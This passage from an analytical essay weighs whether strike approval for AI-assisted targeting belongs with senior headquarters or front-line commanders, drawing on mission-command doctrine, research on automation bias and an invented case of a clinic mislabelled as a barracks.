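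| Autonomous Warfare Command | Central authority, with front-line units choosing more of what they need | Common career fields for robotics | None announced |

Central buying can still affect strike decisions. Whoever writes the contract helps decide what an approver sees, such as the date of a photograph, and which mode is the default. Patriot crews in 2003 had the formal power to hold fire, but the Army had chosen their default mode and training long before. A single command buying for every unit would improve them all if it chose good defaults, but a bad default would spread the same mistake across the force. Units that choose their own tools would make more varied mistakes, which are harder to track but less likely to affect the whole force at once.

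The new command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", together with industry and the rest of the forces. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Pentagon Creates 'Autowarcom' to Expand AI and Drone Capabilities* (2026), also describes a command for building and providing such systems. US Special Operations Command already works largely this way. It has its own budget, buys its own equipment and trains its people, but regional commanders usually direct them in operations. US Cyber Command, by contrast, also conducts operations itself. If the new command follows Cyber Command's model, its general could eventually have the power to approve strikes by autonomous weapons anywhere in the world. The authorities that Project Agincourt is taking to Congress in December do not include that power.

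## The arguments for each kind of command, premise by premise

None of the American decisions of 2026 changed who has the power to approve strikes, so who should have it is still disputed. Each side usually presents its case as a whole, but both cases contain premises that hold only for certain targets, and a few that support a different conclusion from the one their defenders draw.

### The case for deciding close to the target

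The case for decentralised command rests on four premises:

1. Judging a target takes local knowledge. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* takes this view of tactical decisions, which people on the spot have to adapt to the chaos of combat.
2. Junior commanders have that knowledge. The same paper expects AI carried by front-line units to help them further, because they can analyse a situation without waiting for headquarters.
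3. People trained to take initiative will refuse a bad recommendation. Muth came close to this when he wrote that the essence of the German system was the freedom to criticise superiors.
4. Commanders can give their intent to machines as they give it to subordinates. Jensen and Kwon hold this, on one condition.

A soldier who has watched a street knows how people use its buildings today, but someone in the capital is more likely to know that the power station on the edge of town also runs the next province's water pumps. A captain can correctly identify a barracks and still misjudge the harm from hitting the power station beside it. Defenders of local knowledge can reply that the worst mistakes are about the simpler question of what a building is, as at Minab and Belgrade. That is true of the best-known cases, though investigators can more easily find a misidentified building than a slow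 rise in cholera after water pumps fail.

Sharing the danger near a target does not necessarily make people take more care. It can make them less careful, since a frightened platoon may just want the building across the road gone. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that the ground controllers who call in air strikes thought pilots aboard an aircraft had more "skin in the game" than drone pilots and would perform better, although there was no evidence for it.

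Whether junior commanders have the necessary knowledge depends largely on distance. A company may have one small drone and a good view of four streets, while its headquarters has satellites, aircraft and intercepted calls. Headquarters may therefore know far more than the company about a depot 20 kilometres behind the front. Matei and Reed add that mission command presupposes highly proficient units whose leaders share an ethos and a set of tactics. A battalion that arrived last week may also know nothing about the town. The reply is that images from above show walls and vehicles, while a patrol can also talk to residents. Headquarters can send its images to the patrol, but the patrol can't put everything it has learned from ten days in the streets into a report.

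In an invented example, software wrongly nominates 100 buildings as targets, 30 of them in streets that a unit patrols and 70 farther away. If the unit stops 80 per cent of the nearby errors and 10 per cent of the distant ones, it stops 31 in all. A headquarters that stops 35 per cent of both kinds stops 35. If the unit decides on the nearby buildings and headquarters on the distant ones, together they stop 48 or 49. A force may therefore do better to divide targets by who can see them than to have one level decide on them all.

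The premise about refusal is the weakest of the four, because initiative usually means readiness to act without orders, which is different from readiness to refuse a strike. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), Australian doctrine describes initiative as a duty and calls for commanders to manage risk in a way that drives decisive action. A lieutenant who has been praised for years for seizing opportunities may well see the top entry on a ranked list as another opportunity. Kameke was showing initiative when he mistakenly attacked a whole French corps at Spicheren. Even *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence*, which favours delegation, predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will follow AI recommendations without further scrutiny as their confidence in the systems grows.

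Supporters can answer that mission command requires disciplined initiative, which serves the commander's intent. If the general has written "spare the workshops", a captain who refuses to bomb one is carrying out the order. This is a good answer where the intent specifies what to protect and superiors treat a sound refusal as a success. An army could train officers for this with exercises in which the right decision is to hold fire. Without such exercises, there is little reason to expect an officer who is bold about crossing a river to be equally bold about rejecting a target.

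### Can a machine receive a commander's intent?

Jensen and Kwon imagine a soldier who gives a swarm of drones an objective, its wider purpose, and any limits and preferences. The software would report whether the available means suit the objective and how likely the mission is to succeed. For this to work, they say, the soldier and the algorithm must share a set of "contextual reference points". Officers acquire theirs from map exercises, wargames and visits to old battlefields, and Jensen and Kwon want the US Army to record such material as data for its machines. Jensen was less sure in C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), where he called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it was fundamentally incompatible with shifting decisions to algorithms.

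The mutual trust that mission command calls for does not exist between a commander and a machine. Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, using ratings from an earlier work by Bunker. Competence and risk acceptance get a "yes". Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative get "yes and no", depending on the context. Mutual trust gets a "no", because a commander can have confidence in a machine's behaviour but the machine has no confidence in the commander. RUSI's *Trust in AI* likewise describes trust in AI as expectations about its behaviour, without reference to the machine's intentions or morality.

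The missing trust matters for control because a subordinate who trusts a superior will call to say that an order looks wrong. The US Air Force officer Curtis Michael argues in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that people also understand guidance that is hard to program. Suppose the enemy in the river town moves its drones into the furniture workshop overnight. A lieutenant would realise that "spare the workshops" was meant to protect the forty people, not the sheds, and would strike while the place was empty or ask first. A machine with a list of forbidden buildings would leave the drones alone, while one with a limit on civilian deaths would attack. Either result might be acceptable, but no person would have chosen it for this case.

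Mutual trust may be unnecessary for narrow tasks. If a commander tells a weapon to watch one road until six in the morning and attack only tanks, confidence based on testing could be enough, and Hepworth and colleagues agree that simpler tasks have clearer links to orders. Experience can also build confidence. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which ground controllers distrusted drones, but those with more experience working with them were more likely to prefer them. Designers could also make a machine stop and request guidance when it meets a situation outside its reference points. That would help only if the machine recognized the situation as new and the radio link still worked.

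The premise that machines can act on a commander's intent also creates a problem for the rest of the case for decentralised command. If a swarm can act on a general's intent, the general can brief it directly and bypass the captain, whose local knowledge was the reason to decentralise. Someone who wants captains to judge the output of a decision-support system doesn't need this premise, because the intent goes to the captain, not the software.

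### The case for deciding at the top

Four other premises support centralised command:

1. People who approve strikes should answer to political authority. Hill and Niemi argued this from the Cuban blockade.
2. Fewer approval points allow uniform standards and complete records. Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about AI and decisions to go to war, counts internal audit trails among the things that may protect human judgement.
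3. Senior staffs have more information and more time. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* wants some centralisation at the higher levels to keep a shared picture, and describes large language models already helping there to combine intelligence.
4. Superiors can halt errors from above. The same paper describes a headquarters that follows its units through a continuous flow of information and steps in only when necessary.

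*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* traces the demand for answerability to the Enlightenment idea that courts should protect people from arbitrary acts of the state, and points out that a court can punish a commander but not a robot. That is a reason to have a human decide, but it doesn't show that the human must be senior, since a court martial can also try a captain. Voters, however, can remove only politicians, and politicians find it easier to disown a strike they never saw. A minister who has approved the rules, the software and the number of approvers can answer for those without approving each target.

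Closeness to political authority is also a drawback, because a general who knows that the president wants results before a summit may find it harder to say no, and the general's staff may be afraid to say that the evidence is weak. Centralisers can reply that captains face political pressure too, and that people notice when a general resigns, while a captain can be moved to a training post without attracting attention. This reply is strongest where the person applying the pressure cannot end the officer's career, which was the case for NATO's red card holders but is not for acting PLA commanders.

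Uniform standards prevent two neighbouring units from accepting very different civilian risks for the same kind of target. But a bad standard, like a bad default, spreads everywhere at once. If a single cell prepares every file from an obsolete map, the files will share its errors and still agree with one another. Records can also mislead. A headquarters that records strikes per hour but not refusals will get more strikes. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying on numbers, citing the "body count" that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam.

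The remedy for bad records is to record other things, such as the date someone last saw the building, and any objections and what happened to them. But 20 captains can do that too, if they follow the same rules and fill in the same form. The premise therefore supports central rules and records more than central approval of each strike.

The claim that senior staffs have more time is often false once software speeds up nominations. One general with 300 files and a twelve-hour day has 2.4 minutes per file. Ten captains sharing the same files have 24 minutes per file if they do nothing else, but they also have to fight, and a captain who can spare only one hour of the twelve has two minutes per file. A headquarters can avoid overload by appointing deputies with real authority, but it has then delegated the decision, even if only within the headquarters.

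Information also changes as it moves up the chain of command. A sergeant may write, "Two storeys, looks like the old barracks, civilians at the gate on Tuesday." The company shortens this to "barracks, civilians nearby", and the brigade records only "barracks". Matei and Reed consider such condensation useful because it keeps senior leaders from being overwhelmed by detail, and they treat the difference in what each level knows as a foundation of mission command. A reasonable compromise is to condense the report but include a link to the sergeant's original sentence.

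AI makes it less clear who holds the information. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes new command systems in which machines take over much of the work of sorting data, spotting anomalies, connecting signals and suggesting explanations. A general who asks why a building is on the list may find that nobody on the staff put it there. The senior staff has access to more data than the captain but may not understand this entry any better.

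A superior's power to halt a strike is valuable if the superior knows about the error before the bomb falls. But the same hierarchy makes errors harder to stop when they start at the top, because a subordinate must then contradict a superior. Centralisers can answer with a rule that lets anyone in the room pause a strike for ten minutes without giving a reason. That would help a timid analyst if nobody records who uses it. Commanders should also expect some subordinates to check less if they think a superior will catch their mistakes.

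### Do networks centralise command by themselves?

An army may centralise command without choosing to. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that technology tempts leaders to take over decisions. Networks let political and strategic leaders watch a battle live, and a commander who can see every unit may stop coaching subordinates and start moving units like chess pieces. Intermediate headquarters then lose their purpose. Automation speeds up gathering and interpreting information, and leaders centralise the decision itself to react in time. Eventually they may treat AI as an all-seeing oracle and stop consulting their staffs.

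The historical evidence for this is mixed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the whole chain of command watched the 1st Marine Division advance and had the technology to control it more closely than anyone could have controlled a German panzer division in 1940. The division's commander still had freedom of action because his superiors chose not to interfere. In Afghanistan, by contrast, Simonetti and Tripodi report that the theatre commander often had to approve targets that squads and platoons attacked. A government worried about civilian deaths might have wanted this anyway, in which case politics caused the tighter control and the network made it possible.

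A general's limited attention used to protect subordinates, because someone who can follow only two of 60 fights at a time has to leave the other 58 alone. AI makes the warning more serious because software that watches all 60 and flags any unit departing from the plan would remove that protection. The French Army has already observed that some centralising digital tools can discourage subordinates' initiative, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence*. Oversight from above also erodes mutual trust, according to one of the Air University papers. Subordinates who have lost the habit of deciding would need it most when the enemy jams the link. Hepworth and colleagues see dependence on that link as a basic weakness of any system that needs continuous control.

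Losing the staff may weaken control over targeting more than losing the captain's freedom would. A leader who consults the software without analysts or lawyers has nobody to point out that the building might be a school. Simonetti and Tripodi propose keeping experienced senior officers between the machine and the political leader. This would protect human judgement at the top of the chain of command, so their warning is less an argument for delegation than against letting one powerful person use the software without advisers.

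### Will autocracies automate more?

Distrust gives some leaders another motive to centralise. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that autocracies do not trust their people and would find it "inherently attractive" to hand some military decisions to algorithms. He develops the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), where he writes that autocrats fear coups and so often promote officers for loyalty over merit. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime. With remotely operated or AI-enabled forces, a small group of loyalists could run large robotic units from command posts the regime controls.

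A reader who replied to Roff (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, reached the same idea by considering riot-control robots that still need human operators. The regime could gather the operators in a few places, monitor them through digital records, and have a handful of armed loyalists watch over many unarmed operators. It would then need fewer loyal people even if its machines had little autonomy.

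Horowitz also names pressures against autocrats using AI to centralise command. An autocrat who wants to control all use of force may not want to delegate any of it to a machine. Many autocrats also keep several rival armed forces so that none can seize power alone, and concentrating control in a few command posts would undo that. Horowitz thinks Leninist regimes such as China's rely less on such rivalries, which would make them more prone to centralise with AI. Leaders who distrust their officers would also have to trust the engineers who write and update the software, and those engineers might be harder to monitor than the officers.

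Democracies also have reasons to automate. In the 2018 article, Horowitz says automation can put fewer soldiers at risk and let rich countries with small populations or high wages replace scarce recruits with equipment. He said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. The United States, a democracy, developed Patriot and Aegis, which both have automatic modes. The claim that autocracies will automate *more* therefore needs a comparison between similar countries, and Horowitz's argument offers a motive but no such comparison.

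This motive would be most alarming with nuclear weapons, because a leader might use algorithms to reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order. But China has joined the United States, Britain and France in saying that it will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. States may not keep to these statements, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to assess what they will do. He also suggests that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate after a first strike affects how much risk it takes with AI. North Korea might be tempted to automate because it is an autocracy or because its arsenal is vulnerable, and it would be impossible to tell which from its behaviour alone.

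The claim is most plausible for machines that carry out orders and less plausible for software that advises. A ruler who fears disobedience wants fewer people who can say no, but human control is meaningful partly because people are free to say no. That freedom makes an officer like Petrov useful to humanity and worrying to an autocrat. A ruler could, however, get similar obedience without buying autonomous weapons, by frightening the officers and keeping them in the loop.

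### The view that the level matters less

A third position is that armed forces argue too much about who decides. Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because the main danger lies in how people use and over-rely on machines. She expects more from testing, doctrine, organisation and rigorous training, which armed forces control to an unusual degree. RUSI adds that more human oversight of the technology itself will not prevent misuse. On this view, a tired general will approve the wrong building just as a tired major would if the screen shows the same high-confidence label.

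Kahn's example of useful automation is the launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The flight manual tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick while the catapult fires, because the computer sets the angle better and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible but stays out of the loop. The example shows that more human involvement can make an action less safe. However, it applies poorly to targeting, because crews repeat nearly the same launch thousands of times and know within seconds whether it worked, while a wrong target label may go unnoticed for months.

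*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that a model must have "cognitive fit" with the people who use it as well as being reliable. A small targeting cell might do better with slightly less accurate software that shows the date of every photograph than with a more accurate program that shows only a score. Heng wants governments to train decision-makers, strengthen the people whose job is to challenge assumptions, and build institutions that support both. In a targeting cell, that could mean one officer who must argue that each building is *not* a target. But Heng writes about decisions to go to war, which normally allow longer discussion than a strike. An officer with 72 seconds would probably have time only to repeat a standard objection.

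Patriot's history supports this position, because its default mode changed while the chain of command apparently did not. In the experiments, training and workload also affected how people responded to wrong advice. But no study has compared the effect of these factors with the effect of moving a decision up or down the chain of command, so the claim that this "matters less" is a judgement.

Senior leaders normally choose the software, the training and the number of approvers, so a force that improves all three relies on those leaders to make good decisions. A rule that protects dissent also does little if the people who use it stop getting promoted. Whether they are promoted depends on command culture, not on the rank of the person who signs. The third position is therefore a better argument against focusing on rank than against caring about how an army treats disagreement.

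### A clinic in a former barracks

An invented case shows how these arguments work together. An army left a barracks six years ago, and the health ministry opened a clinic in the building two years later. The enemy's target database still lists it as a barracks, and three later entries have copied that label. Software detects vehicles arriving each morning and an aerial on the roof, and nominates the building as a target with 88 per cent confidence. The law of war gives clinics special protection, so a strike based on this record would be a grave mistake.

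Two pieces of evidence could expose it. The ministry has sent the attacking force's headquarters a list of clinics with street addresses but no coordinates, so the software has not matched this clinic to the no-strike list. A sergeant who watched the road last week also saw mothers carrying children inside.

| Step | General at headquarters decides | Captain near the front decides |
|---|---|---|
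| Nomination | Missed: software uses the old label | Missed for the same reason |
| Identification | Missed: four entries agree, but all come from one survey | Caught if the captain asks the sergeant |
| No-strike check | Caught if the liaison officer has time to look up the street | Missed: the captain has only coordinates |
| Civilian estimate | Missed: software counts the occupants as soldiers | Missed for the same reason |
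| Approval | Caught if a doubtful analyst speaks and the general listens | Caught if the captain distrusts a six-year-old record |
| Last look | Missed at night: the aircrew see a dark building | Caught by day if the captain's drone shows the queue |
| Halt from above | Nobody above is checking | Caught if headquarters compares the plan with the ministry's list in time |

Small changes in the story reverse the result. If the clinic is 40 kilometres behind the front, no sergeant has watched the road, and the captain loses the best chance of catching the error. If headquarters has 300 files that day, the liaison officer doesn't look up the street. If the general has already told the president about a "barracks strike" planned for tonight, the analyst may keep quiet. If the captain's battalion is competing with its neighbour to strike the most targets, the captain may not look for the sergeant.

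Suppose the sergeant's evidence and the ministry's list each have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the decision-maker, provided that person is at the right level to receive them. Either command structure alone then fails to identify the clinic half the time. If both levels must check and their chances are independent, they both fail only a quarter of the time. There would be no such gain if both relied on the old database.

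A different software default could help in either structure. The software could block any building from being submitted for approval unless someone has confirmed its current use within the past 30 days, and could send the request for confirmation to both the liaison officer and the nearest unit. The general and the captain would then probably both learn about the clinic. The rule would delay strikes on real barracks, and it would fail if someone confirmed a building's use just by rereading the old entry. A commander in a hurry might also want to waive the rule, and then the level of command would matter again, because a captain would have to ask a superior for permission, while the general might have nobody to ask.
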